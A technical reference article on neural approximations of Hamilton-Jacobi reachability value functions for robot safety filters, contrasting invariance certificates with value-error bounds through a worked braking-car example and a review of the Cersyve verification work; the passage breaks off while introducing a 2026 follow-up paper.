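# Two guarantees for learned safety functions: an invariant safe set, or a bounded distance to the true Hamilton-Jacobi value

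## Safe sets, value functions and the two guarantees

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is a method for finding the states from which a controlled system, such as a car, a drone or a robot, can avoid failure. It computes a value function, which gives the lowest safety margin the system will have from each state onward if its controller makes the best possible choices. Engineers use value functions in safety filters, which pass a controller's action when it is safe and replace it otherwise.

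Exact value functions require too much computation for systems with more than about six variables, so researchers train neural networks to approximate them. An approximation error near the edge of the safe region can let a filter pass an action that leads to a crash. Two guarantees address this problem. An invariance certificate is a proof that the region a network marks safe is safe and that some controller can keep the system inside it. A value-error bound is a proof that the network's values lie within a stated distance of the true ones. Papers use words such as "verified" and "certified" for both.

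### Why satisfying the constraint now is not enough

A controlled system has a state x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, which changes according to

ẋ = f(x, u, d).

Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, u is the control (brake, throttle, steering) and d is a disturbance such as wind. The control must stay within fixed limits, since brakes and motors have a maximum force. The safety margin ℓ(x) represents the safety constraint and is non-negative where the constraint holds and negative where the system violates it. For collision avoidance, ℓ(x) is usually the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive outside the obstacle and negative inside. Papers differ on the sign. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) counts a state as safe when its function is at most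 zero, which reverses every inequality.

A positive margin does not make a state safe. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The margin is +10, but the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it can't avoid the crash. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses the term "inevitable collision states" for states like this, where the system has not yet collided but its dynamics make a collision unavoidable.

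Invariance accounts for the dynamics. A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some admissible control keeps the system in the set for ever. It is policy-invariant if a given policy π, a fixed rule that picks the control from the state, keeps the system in the set for ever from every starting state in it. Every policy-invariant set is control-invariant, because π itself supplies the control. If the constraint holds everywhere in a control-invariant set, the system can operate there indefinitely without violating it.

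Invariance alone does not guarantee that a set is large. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) points out that even the empty set is invariant, since it contains no state that could violate the definition. Any union of control-invariant sets is also control-invariant, so there is a largest control-invariant set inside the constraint. It consists of exactly the states from which the system can satisfy the constraint forever. Any set contained in it is an inner approximation.

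### The true value function

Whether a state is safe is a yes-or-no question, and such questions are awkward to compute with. The trick, which Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe as turning a "game of kind" into a "game of degree", is to ask for a number whose sign gives the answer. That number is the smallest margin along the trajectory, under the best control. With a deadline T and no disturbance, the true value function is

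V*(t, x) = max over controls of the minimum of ℓ(x(s)) for s between t and T,

where x(s) is the state at time s on the trajectory that starts from x at time t. Without a deadline, the minimum runs over the whole future and V* depends on x alone. The car above has an infinite-horizon value of 10 − 25 = −15: under full braking, if the wall were not solid, it would come to rest 15 metres past the wall's face.

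When there is a disturbance, V* also takes the worst case over it. The standard assumption is that the disturbance at each instant can depend on the control up to and including that instant, but not on later controls. This assumption is pessimistic but useful, because a state that is safe under it is also safe when the disturbance can depend on less information.

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) show that the states where the infinite-horizon V* is non-negative form the largest control-invariant set inside the constraint. They also prove that {V* ≥ α} is control-invariant for any α ≥ 0. A controller can therefore apply any control while V* is positive, provided it switches to the value-maximising control at the boundary.

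A finite horizon gives a weaker guarantee. The non-negative set of a finite-horizon V* contains the states from which the system can stay safe until the deadline T, but, as Derajić notes, it is not in general invariant beyond T. For example, if the car is 22 metres from the wall and the deadline is one second away, it covers 16 metres under full braking before the deadline, so its finite-horizon value is +6. But it needs 25 metres in total to stop, so its infinite-horizon value is −3.

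A state where V* is exactly zero may be safe or unsafe. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, correct earlier theorems on this point. They construct a system whose disturbance can only be −1 or +1, and show that the controller wins from some zero-value states and loses from others. They repair the theorem by requiring that, for each control, the velocities the disturbance can produce form a convex set, and by counting only states with V* > 0 as safe. They add that practitioners need not worry much. The common convention of counting zero as safe is inexact only on the boundary where V* = 0.

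### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

V* satisfies a partial differential equation, which is easiest to read backwards from the deadline. At time T nothing lies ahead, so the value equals the margin. Now move the starting time back by a moment. If the best control can hold the value steady or raise it, the extra moment costs nothing and the value stays as it was. If the value falls even under the best control, the extra moment lowers it by exactly that loss. In symbols:

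D_tV + min{0, H(x, D_xV)} = 0, with V(T, x) = ℓ(x),

H(x, p) = max over u of min over d of p · f(x, u, d).

D_tV is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state, and D_xV is its gradient across states. H, the Hamiltonian, is the best rate of change of V that the control can achieve against the worst disturbance. The minimum with zero stops later improvements from cancelling an earlier low point. For example, a car that hits a wall still counts as having failed if it then reverses away. Many papers write the same problem as min{ℓ − V, D_tV + H} = 0, where the first term caps the value at the current margin. Over an infinite horizon, the time derivative drops out of this form, leaving min{ℓ − V, H} = 0. The residual of any other function at a point is the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equation there.

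The terminal condition V(T, x) = ℓ(x) matters because any constant function has zero derivatives and so satisfies the first equation, but contains no information about the obstacle.

V* usually has kinks, for example where braking and swerving are equally good, and it has no gradient there. Mathematicians therefore use viscosity solutions, which they test at each point with smooth functions that touch the graph from above or below. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert, 2025) explains why simpler definitions don't work. Requiring a solution to be continuously differentiable everywhere often rules out every solution, while requiring differentiability only almost everywhere often allows more than one.

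### From grids to networks

The traditional method solves the equation by storing V at the nodes of a grid and stepping backwards from T. With 101 nodes per variable, three variables need about a million nodes, six need about a trillion, and ten need about 10²⁰. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six state variables, which excludes a full model of a quadrotor.

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Nobody has correct values to train on in high dimension, so *DeepReach* trains the network on the equation itself. The loss, computed at randomly sampled points, is the mismatch with ℓ at the deadline plus the residual at earlier times. Training starts at the deadline and works backward in time, as a grid solver does. The residual involves the network's derivatives, which the usual ReLU networks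 represent badly because they are piecewise linear, so *DeepReach* uses sine activations.

The first test of the method was a pursuit problem between two vehicles, which has three variables and a nearly analytic solution. The network misclassified the safety of 0.43% of the state space by volume. Training took 20 hours for a nine-variable problem with three vehicles and 25 hours for a ten-variable problem in which two cars pass a stranded third. Neither of these larger problems has a grid solution to compare the results with.

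Even an error of 0.43% matters, because it lies along the boundary, where a safety filter has to act. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) observe that DeepReach's errors fall on both sides of the true boundary. DeepReach can therefore mark an unsafe state safe, which is the failure the filter exists to prevent, whereas marking a safe state unsafe only reduces performance. Jang and Xiao respond by training subsolutions, functions that can only understate safety. Bansal and Tomlin themselves conceded that prediction errors make theoretical safety guarantees hard to give, and both guarantees below are attempts to address that problem.

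### The two guarantees

Let W be a learned function. Its claimed set is the set of states it marks safe, {x : W(x) ≥ 0}.

W is an **invariance certificate** if a proof establishes two conditions:

- Containment: the constraint holds throughout the claimed set, so W(x) ≥ 0 implies ℓ(x) ≥ 0.
- Invariance: from every state of the claimed set, some admissible control keeps the system in the claimed set for ever.

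Yang and colleagues work in discrete time with a fixed policy π, where the invariance condition is that W(x) ≥ 0 implies W(f_π(x)) ≥ 0, with f_π(x) the next state under π. By induction, a system that starts in the claimed set stays in it, and containment ensures that every state it visits satisfies the constraint. The claimed set is therefore an inner approximation of the largest safe set. Invariance and containment depend only on the sign of W, and an empty claimed set satisfies both.

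W has a **value-error bound** ε on a domain X if a proof establishes

|W(t, x) − V*(t, x)| ≤ ε for every state x in X and every time t in the stated interval.

For an infinite-horizon value, the time argument drops out. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) aims to provide this guarantee for finite horizons. It bounds the residual over the whole domain and uses that to bound the distance to V*. The bound limits error in both directions. With ε = 0.3, a state where W = 0.5 has a true value of at least 0.2 and is safe until the deadline. A state where W = 0.1 is in the claimed set, but its true value is between −0.2 and 0.4, so the bound doesn't establish whether it is safe.

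A value-error bound compares W with one particular function, V*, which the dynamics, the margin and the horizon determine uniquely, whereas many different functions can be invariance certificates for the same system. Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert draw the same contrast between value functions and control barrier functions, a popular family of certificates that limit how fast a system may approach the edge of a safe set. Yang and colleagues state that their two conditions make the claimed set valid without making the network a solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. They chose these conditions because they consider it almost impossible to verify exactly that a neural network satisfies the equation.

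### Three functions that share a name

In this literature, "value function" refers to at least three different objects, and being close to "the value function" means something different for each.

V* assumes the best possible control. The policy value function V^π is the worst margin along the trajectory when a given policy π chooses every control. It never exceeds V*, because V* is the maximum over all possible controls, including those π chooses, and it can be far lower. For a driver who never brakes, V^π is negative whenever the car is moving towards the wall, however far away the wall is. The non-negative set of V^π is still a safe region for π, and it is policy-invariant because if the worst margin over the whole future is non-negative, so is the worst margin from the next step onwards. Yang and colleagues approximate V^π, so even a network that fits it perfectly may not match V*.

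The discounted value gives extra weight to the present margin. For a fixed policy it solves

V_γ(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), V_γ(f_π(x))},

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Its appeal is computational. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, showed that discounting turns the computation into a contraction, a repeated update that converges to a single answer, and so opens it to reinforcement learning. But a comfortable margin now can outweigh a violation to come, so the non-negative set of V_γ can include unsafe states even when the computation is exact, as Yang and colleagues warn.

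### What "formally verified" means

A property is formally verified when a proof covers every state in a stated region of a mathematical model. For neural networks, a solver usually searches the region for a state that violates the property, and the property is proved if the solver can rule out every such state. Yang and colleagues encode the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solanki and colleagues use dReal, a solver that works with ranges of real numbers and can handle sines and exponentials. When the search finds a violating state, both groups train the network further on it and search again.

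A low training loss, like a sampled test, gives evidence about the property at only finitely many states. Such evidence can easily miss violations in high dimensions. Suppose the violations fill a box that spans 1% of the range of each of six variables. The box takes up one part in 10¹² of the volume, so a million random samples have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. Proving the property can be slow, however. Yang and colleagues report that verifying a relatively small network for a four-variable system can take more than two hours on an ordinary computer.

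Either guarantee applies to the real system only if f describes that system and disturbances stay within their stated bounds. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) compares these assumptions to an operational design domain, the conditions under which an engineered product is supposed to work. Fisac and colleagues tested a case outside these conditions by switching on a fan that the model had not accounted for while a small quadrotor was learning to fly close to the ground. The quadrotor could hit the ground even under a safety policy designed to withstand disturbances. It no longer did so once they added a check that compared the observed motion with the model's predictions and made the vehicle retreat when the two disagreed.

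## A worked example: braking before a wall

The example of a car driving towards a wall shows that neither guarantee implies the other. One function below is a valid invariance certificate, although its values differ from the true Hamilton-Jacobi value by up to 120 metres. Another is always within a centimetre of the true value, but the control derived from it drives the car into the wall. The calculations are original to this reference, except where a paper is named, and readers can check them by hand.

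The car is p metres from the wall and approaches it at v metres per second. Its controller sets the acceleration u, which cannot exceed 1 metre per second squared in either direction:

ṗ = −v, v̇ = u, −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

Full braking is u = −1. A negative v means the car is backing away. The margin is the distance to the wall, ℓ = p. Control engineers call this system the double integrator and often use it as a first test. Yang and colleagues include it in their benchmark, and Solanki and colleagues use it as their case study.

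### The true value function

Under full braking the car takes v seconds to stop and covers v²/2 metres. No other control does better: after s seconds the speed is at least v − s whatever the controller does, so in the first v seconds the car covers at least v²/2. A car that is standing still or backing away can keep its present distance. Hence

V*(p, v) = p − v²/2 for v > 0, and V*(p, v) = p for v ≤ 0.

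This function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. For v > 0 its gradient is 1 in p and −v in v, so its rate of change under control u is −v − vu. The best control is full braking, u = −1, which makes the rate exactly zero. Every other control lowers V*, so V* has no slack, which matters for the second candidate.

All areas and errors below refer to the box 0 ≤ p ≤ 8, 0 ≤ v ≤ 4. The truly safe states are those with p ≥ v²/2, which fill two thirds of the box.

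### A safe set with the wrong values

The first candidate is

W = p − c·v² for v > 0, and W = p for v ≤ 0,

with a constant c of at least 1/2. Containment is immediate, because W ≥ 0 implies p ≥ c·v² ≥ 0. For invariance, suppose the car brakes fully. Then p changes at the rate −v and v² at the rate −2v, so

dW/dt = −v + 2cv = (2c − 1)v ≥ 0.

W never decreases while the car moves towards the wall. When the car stops, W equals p, which is still non-negative, and the car can stay where it is. The claimed set is therefore control-invariant, and W is an invariance certificate. Jang and Xiao use the same argument for subsolutions in general: a subsolution cannot decrease along the trajectory, and it never exceeds the margin.

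The values can be far from V*. The gap is (c − 1/2)v², with a maximum of 16(c − 1/2) at v = 4. The claimed set also shrinks as c grows, but more slowly. Its area is 1/√(2c) times that of the truly safe set.

| c | Share of the truly safe area claimed | Largest value error | Braking strength for which W is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 71% | 8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 50% | 24 | 1/4 |
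| 8 | 25% | 120 | 1/16 |

The last column shows where these functions come from. A driver who always brakes at strength b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so p − c·v² is the exact policy value function for braking at strength 1/(2c). For half-strength braking, V^π is up to 8 metres below V*.

The error of 120 occurs at p = 8, v = 4, where the car can just stop in time. The true value there is 0, and W is −120. Inside the claimed set for c = 8, the error never exceeds 7.5, because that set contains only speeds up to 1. An error of 7.5 is still large, since V* never exceeds 8 in the box.

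Value error is a poor guide to safety here. With c = 1/4, which is below the permitted range, the largest error is 4, half that of the valid certificate with c = 1. But this function overestimates the true value, so it marks the state p = 4, v = 4 safe even though the car needs 8 metres to stop.

A function can have a large value error and still certify the entire true safe set. For example, 1000·V* has the same sign as V* everywhere, so its claimed set is exactly the true safe set, but its largest value error in the box is 7,992.

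*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a closely related braking problem, in discrete time and with the opposite sign. The car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, and a hand-made barrier function has the form −d + k·v², where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the car's speed. At k = 0.05 the barrier equals the value function of full braking. At k = 0.5 its safe region is smaller, and a simulated car brakes at once from a state where the k = 0.05 version lets it hold its speed for a while. In this report's sign convention, a certificate whose values are too low causes this kind of excess caution.

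### Accurate values and a crash

The second candidate adds a fine ripple to the true value:

W = V* + 0.01·sin(1000v) for v > 0, and W = V* for v ≤ 0.

W is continuous and differs from V* by at most 0.01, or one centimetre, at every state, so it has a value-error bound with ε = 0.01. Every state with W ≥ 0.01 therefore has V* ≥ 0 and is truly safe. The set {W ≥ 0.01} also contains every state with V* ≥ 0.02, and those states make up 99.6% of the truly safe area, compared with 71% for the first candidate with c = 1.

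But the car cannot always be kept in this set. The gradient of W in v is

−v + 10·cos(1000v),

where the factor of 10 is the ripple's height, 0.01, times its frequency, 1000. The first term is never larger than 4 in the box, so the cosine decides the sign, and the sign changes about every 0.003 metres per second. At the speeds where the gradient crosses zero, the control has no immediate effect on W. Only the car's motion towards the wall counts, and W falls at the rate v.

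One such speed is v ≈ 1.0005. At that speed, a car at the distance where W is exactly 0.01, about half a metre from the wall, is truly safe, but only just. But W starts to fall at about 1 metre per second whether the car brakes, coasts or accelerates. The car therefore leaves {W ≥ 0.01} immediately, so the set is not control-invariant.

The true safe set is bounded by the smooth curve p = v²/2. The edge of {W ≥ 0.01} follows the same curve but has teeth, each 2 centimetres high and about 0.006 metres per second wide. A braking car moves parallel to the smooth curve, so if it starts close to the edge, it leaves and re-enters {W ≥ 0.01} about 160 times a second. The car is in no danger, because V* stays constant.

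Raising the threshold α does not remove the teeth. If the edge of {W ≥ α} still contains moving states, it passes through speeds at which the gradient in v is zero, and the same argument applies. The sets {V* ≥ α} have no teeth and are control-invariant.

The ripples in W degrade the choice of control more. Controllers based on a value function, including Jang and Xiao's, commonly pick the control that makes the function rise fastest at the present state. In this system u affects W only through v, so this greedy rule accelerates where the gradient in v is positive and brakes where it is negative. For V* the gradient is −v, so the rule always brakes. For the rippled W, the rule steers the speed to the nearest local maximum of W in v and holds it there by braking when the car goes slightly faster and accelerating when it goes slightly slower.

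The car starts 8 metres from the wall at 1 metre per second. The true value is 7.5, since the car needs half a metre to stop, and W is 7.508. The gradient in v is about +4.6, so the greedy control accelerates. Within a thousandth of a second the speed reaches 1.0005, where W has a local maximum in v, and the speed stays there. The car hits the wall about 8 seconds later. W falls from 7.508 to about −0.49 as the car approaches, but no small change in speed would raise W.

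The same thing happens from every starting speed in the box, because the local maxima are only 0.006 apart. The greedy control even makes a stationary car start creeping towards the wall, because the ripple slopes upward at v = 0.

### What a bound on values leaves open

Invariance and the choice of control both depend on the gradient of W, which determines how W changes as the system moves. A bound on |W − V*| does not limit this gradient. A ripple in W with height a and frequency ω adds at most a to the value error, but its slope reaches a·ω. If a is one millionth and ω is ten million, the slope is 10, and the greedy control still holds the car's speed all the way to the wall. The same failure can occur under any positive bound on the value error.

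Limiting the error's curvature as well as its size would limit its slope. If an error on the real line is at most ε in size and its second derivative is at most M in size, its slope is at most √(2εM). The ripple has ε = 0.01 and M = 10,000, so its slope could be up to about 14, and it is actually 10. To guarantee a slope of at most 0.1 with the same ε, M would have to be 0.5 or less. A value-error bound, as defined earlier, does not limit curvature.

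Invariance and control choice can also fail separately. Put the same ripple in the position instead of the speed:

W = V* + 0.01·sin(1000p).

For v > 0 the gradient in v is now exactly −v, so the greedy control correctly applies full braking. Under full braking, however, W changes at the rate −10v·cos(1000p), which is negative for half of all positions. No other control gives a higher rate, so the set {W ≥ 0.01} is still not invariant.

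This happens because V* has no slack. Even the best control only holds V* constant, so any error that makes the rate negative at the edge destroys invariance, however gentle the error's slope. The first candidate with c = 1 has slack because W rises at rate v under full braking, and it can absorb an added error that lowers this rate by less than v. A gentle slope does less harm to the choice of control. If a ripple in speed has a maximum slope of 0.01 instead of 10, the greedy control brakes correctly at every speed above 0.01 and gets stuck only below that.

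Jones and Peet (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Bounding the Error of Value Functions in Sobolev Norm*. Their controllers minimise a total cost over a fixed time instead of optimising the worst margin, but the control is derived from the value function in the same way. The error is the largest error in the value plus the largest errors in its derivatives. The extra cost of the resulting controller is at most a known constant times that sum.

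They also show why the derivatives must be included, and why a small average error in them is not enough. In their example the state obeys ẋ = xu, with u between −1 and 1, and the aim is to make x as small as possible after one second. Starting from x = 1, the best controller reaches about 0.37. They subtract a narrow bump from the true value function at x = 0.75, then make the bump both lower and narrower. If it shrinks at a suitable rate, the value error and the gradient error averaged over the state space both go to zero, but the bump's steepest slope keeps growing. The controller based on this altered value function drives x to the bottom of the dip at 0.75 and holds it there, much as the greedy rule holds the car's speed.

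A large gradient error is not always harmful. Jones and Peet construct another function whose gradient error grows without limit while its controller approaches the best possible cost, because the error lies entirely in directions in which the system cannot move. The ripple in position is a milder case. It is as steep as the ripple in speed, but it does not change the comparison between braking and accelerating.

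The ripple in speed is an artificial error that training would probably remove. A method that bounds the residual, as Solanki and colleagues' does, would reject it, because the residual is as large as v at speeds where the gradient in v is zero. But wrong gradients are still a practical problem. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) write in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* that networks have difficulty representing gradients reliably in long-horizon, high-dimensional and non-smooth problems. The best safety control in such problems is usually "bang-bang", meaning that each control input sits at one of its limits, and the sign of a gradient term determines which. When that term is near zero, a small error can turn full braking into full acceleration.

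Feng and colleagues avoid the gradient by simulating one time step with the input at its upper limit and another at its lower limit, then comparing the network's values at the two resulting states. They train a separate control network on the inputs that give the better value. For the car with the ripple in speed, the true values after braking and accelerating for Δt seconds differ by 2vΔt + Δt², and the ripple can change that difference by at most 0.02. The method is therefore certain to select braking when vΔt exceeds 0.01. With 20 steps a second, this holds at every speed above 0.2 metres per second.

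With a value-error bound of ε, the option that a controller of this kind chooses has a true value at most 2ε below that of the better option. These losses can add up from step to step. Over 8 seconds at 20 steps a second, the total could reach 160 × 0.02 = 3.2 metres. At 1,000 steps a second it could reach 160 metres, which is too large to guarantee anything for a car that starts 8 metres from the wall. Jones and Peet quote a related bound for discounted costs in discrete time, 2αε/(1 − α) with discount factor α. At α = 0.99 this is 198ε, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1.

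### Repairing the second candidate

The rippled function fails when it is used to choose the control, but it still identifies safe states accurately, so the fix is to choose the control some other way. The driver can do anything while W is above 0.01, and the car brakes fully whenever W is at or below 0.01.

The proof uses V* and does not require {W ≥ 0.01} to be invariant. If the car starts in a state with W ≥ 0.01, then V* ≥ 0 at the start. The driver is in control only while W > 0.01, when V* is positive. Whenever W ≤ 0.01, the car brakes, and braking cannot lower V*. So V* never becomes negative, and the car never hits the wall. W may cross the threshold many times while the car slows down, which would make the ride jerky. A filter can avoid this by continuing to brake until the car stops.

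The filter is only slightly more cautious than it needs to be. Wherever W is at most 0.01, V* is at most 0.02, so the filter never intervenes while the car could still stop more than 2 centimetres short of the wall. The first candidate with c = 1 is much more cautious. At 4 metres per second, it requires 16 metres of clear road, although the car can stop in 8 under full braking.

The repair depends on full braking achieving V*, which the value-error bound does not establish. Suppose the backup policy brakes at half strength instead. At v = 2 and p = 2.02, the true value is 0.02, so W is at least 0.01 and the state counts as safe. But half-strength braking needs 4 metres to stop from that speed, so the car hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. A bound on the distance to V* establishes that some control avoids the wall, but a separate proof is needed to show that a particular backup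 policy does.

For full braking, the stopping-distance formula is that proof. Other systems rarely have such a formula, so the designer must prove that the backup is safe on some region. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) starts from such a region for this car, with the same limits on u and full braking as the backup. In the notation used here, the region is p ≥ 2 + (v + 1)²/2. Under full braking, p − 2 − (v + 1)²/2 rises by exactly 1 every second, so the braking car cannot leave the region. The region covers only about 38% of the truly safe area in the box, and the paper's method enlarges it by computing more states from which the car can safely reach it.

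Once Yang and colleagues have verified an invariance certificate for a policy π, they need no separate proof of this kind, because π can serve as the backup from any state in the claimed set.

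## Verified invariance: the Cersyve value networks and their 2026 successor

For systems without a stopping-distance formula, such as a robot arm or a cart balancing a pole, Yang and colleagues use a solver to prove that a backup policy is safe. They first posted the work in 2024, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2025, and the AI conference AAAI reprinted the abstract in March 2026. Their benchmark and code are called Cersyve, from "certificate synthesis and verification".

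### Two conditions in place of an equation

Yang and colleagues fix the policy π before they train the value network. For a fixed policy in discrete time, the policy value function satisfies

V^π(x) = min{ℓ(x), V^π(f_π(x))}.

In words, the worst margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the worst margin from the next step on. The network W approximates V^π, but the solver checks only the containment and invariance conditions. For every state x in the state space, which is a box, W(x) ≥ 0 must imply both ℓ(x) ≥ 0 (containment) and W(f_π(x)) ≥ 0 (invariance).

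Both conditions follow from the equation, because if the lower of two numbers is non-negative, so is the other. But they don't imply the equation, because if a region satisfies the constraint and π never leaves it, a function equal to +1 inside the region and −1 outside also meets both conditions.

Yang and colleagues call the two conditions "only necessary conditions" for an exact solution. They do not verify the equation itself because the network has approximation errors. That is a good reason not to test for exact equality, but a solver could still check whether the two sides ever differ by more than some tolerance δ. Every function in their solver's problem is piecewise linear, so the difference between the two sides is too, and the same kind of program could search for its maximum. Solanki and colleagues bound a residual in continuous time over a finite horizon. Turning δ into a distance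 from V^π is harder over an infinite horizon, and a filter that uses π as its backup does not need that distance.

The title is harder to defend, because the proof is about the network's claimed set, while "Formally verified neural value function" sounds like a proof about the size of its values. The abstract, which Yang and colleagues kept unchanged for the 2026 reprint, also reports "verified neural value functions" on all tasks. Their formal problem statement is more precise. It defines the goal as a network whose claimed set is a "verified feasible region", meaning a region from which π satisfies the constraint for ever.

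### How a solver checks a network

A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units is piecewise linear: it divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each one. Yang and colleagues require the margin, the dynamics and the policy to be piecewise linear as well. The solver then looks for two kinds of counterexample:

- a state x in the box with W(x) ≥ 0 and ℓ(x) ≤ 0
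- a state x in the box with W(x) ≥ 0 and W(f_π(x)) ≤ 0

If neither kind exists, both conditions hold throughout the box.

To write this as a mixed-integer linear program, the encoding gives each ReLU unit a variable δ that is either 0 or 1. Let a be the unit's input and z its output, and suppose that a stays between a negative number L and a positive number U over the whole box. The encoding requires

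z ≥ a, z ≥ 0, z ≤ a − L(1 − δ), z ≤ Uδ.

Setting δ = 1 forces z = a, and setting δ = 0 forces z = 0. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no δ.

Each value network is small, with two hidden layers of 32 units, but the invariance check includes it twice, once at x and once at the next state. For six of the nine tasks, the check also includes a dynamics network of the same size, which makes up to 192 zero-or-one choices, one per hidden unit. A solver can often rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work doubles with every extra choice.

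Yang and colleagues therefore train the networks to have fewer linear pieces. During pre-training, they compare each sampled state with a slightly perturbed copy and penalise the network when the two states activate different units. This penalty cut the proof time for a unicycle model from 2,597.5 seconds to 11.6. For a planar quadrotor, training without the penalty exceeded the two-hour limit, while the final proof took 2.9 seconds when the penalty was used.

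The solver's answer is slightly inexact because the program uses ≤ 0 where the logic requires < 0, and because numerical solvers tolerate tiny constraint violations. Both enlarge the search, so they can cause false alarms on the edge of the claimed set, but they do not make the solver miss real counterexamples. In practice, W has to pass with a small margin.

### Train, attack, verify

Pre-training fits W to the discounted equation at sampled states, which tends to make the claimed set too large. The next stage is an attack that uses gradient search to find states that break either condition. These states lie near the edge of the claimed set, where an ordinary search tends to stop, so Yang and colleagues make the search turn and follow the edge. On the robot arm, training with this search took about 25,000 iterations to succeed, while training with the ordinary search had not succeeded after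 100,000.

The solver is much slower than the attack and returns only one counterexample at a time, so it runs only after the attack stops finding any. If the solver finds one, training resumes.

Training corrects two kinds of counterexample. If W marks a violating state as safe, training lowers W there. If one step of π leads out of the claimed set, training raises W at the next state relative to the current one. Neither correction uses the value equation, so nothing keeps W close to V^π after pre-training, and the finished certificate may be further from V^π than the network that failed the checks.

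The easiest way to satisfy both conditions is to shrink the claimed safe set. When Yang and colleagues trained only on counterexamples, the robot arm's claimed set ended up empty, and the cart-pole's contained 1.4% of the states it could have included. An empty set satisfies both conditions, so verification does not detect this shrinkage.

To counter the shrinkage, they look for states just outside the claimed set that satisfy the constraint and from which one step of π leads into it. Adding such a state to an invariant set leaves the set invariant, so training raises W at these states. This raised both tasks to about 40%.

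The method can fail. The attack may keep finding counterexamples indefinitely, or the solver may keep finding ones that the attack misses. The solver can also run out of time, and the claimed set can still become empty.

### Nine tasks

Yang and colleagues obtained verified networks for all nine tasks in their benchmark. Each took less than 15 minutes of fine-tuning and verification on an eight-core processor.

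| Task | State variables | Replaced by a fitted network | Solver runs | Final proof (seconds) | True feasible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.940 |
| Pendulum | 2 | dynamics | 1 | 3.9 | 0.962 |
| Unicycle | 3 | dynamics and constraint | 1 | 11.6 | 0.911 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | nothing | 4 | 1.4 | 0.750 |
| Planar quadrotor | 4 | dynamics | 1 | 2.9 | 0.906 |
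| Cart-pole | 4 | dynamics | 1 | 171.5 | 0.404 |
| Point mass | 4 | dynamics and constraint | 4 | 48.2 | 0.594 |
| Robot dog | 5 | dynamics and constraint | 2 | 311.9 | 0.872 |
| Robot arm | 6 | constraint | 15 | 5.5 | 0.403 |

Proof time depends on more than the number of state variables. The robot arm has the most variables, but its dynamics are linear, and its final proof took 5.5 seconds. The cart-pole has two fewer variables but nonlinear dynamics, and its proof took about 30 times as long.

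None of the tasks has more than six variables, roughly the practical limit for grid methods. Yang and colleagues could therefore have computed V^π or V* on a grid for at least the smaller tasks and measured how far the networks were from it, but they report no such comparison.

### What the true feasible rate measures

The last column gives the true feasible rate, which is the share of feasible states that W marks safe. To find feasible states, Yang and colleagues sample states at random from the box and simulate 100 steps of π from each. A state counts as feasible if its trajectory never violates the constraint.

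A state that survives 100 steps might fail later. If it does, a verified network's W correctly leaves it out, but it still counts as a miss. Apart from sampling error, the 100-step limit can therefore only make a verified network's reported rate too low. Yang and colleagues consider 100 steps long enough in most cases.

The rate does not count unsafe states that W marks as safe, so a network that marked every state as safe would score 1.0. The rate is therefore informative only alongside the proof, which rules out such errors.

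The score does not measure the distance to V* either, because it uses only the sign of W and compares W with what π can do, not with what the best controller can do. In the worked example, the exact V^π for half-strength braking would score 1.0, although it marks only 71% of the truly safe area as safe.

Every policy in the benchmark except the robot dog's is a linear controller clipped to the control limits. The cart-pole's 0.404 means the certificate covers about 40% of the states that one such controller keeps safe. The certificate covers at most about 40% of the states that the best controller could keep safe, and possibly much less.

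### The robot dog

One of the nine tasks allowed a comparison with a network already used on a real robot. He et al. (2024) had trained this neural value function, without verifying it, for a four-legged robot running past obstacles, and used it to decide when to switch from a fast policy to a recovery policy.

Yang and colleagues picked a starting state from which the policy runs into an obstacle and evaluated both networks along the trajectory. The unverified network classified the starting state as safe, then switched to unsafe before the collision. The verified network classified every state on the trajectory as unsafe.

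This single trajectory is enough to show that the unverified network's claimed set is not invariant under the policy, but it does not show how common such states are. The experiment also ran the same policy until the collision, so it does not test whether He and colleagues' switch to the recovery policy would have come in time.

In the slice of the state space that Yang and colleagues plot, the verified network removed unsafe states from its safe set on one side of the obstacle and added safe ones on the other, so it was not simply more cautious.

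### Larger certified sets in 2026

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the two conditions and the final solver check but replaces the gradient-based attack. That attack finds isolated counterexamples near its starting points, and the slow solver has to find any it misses one by one.

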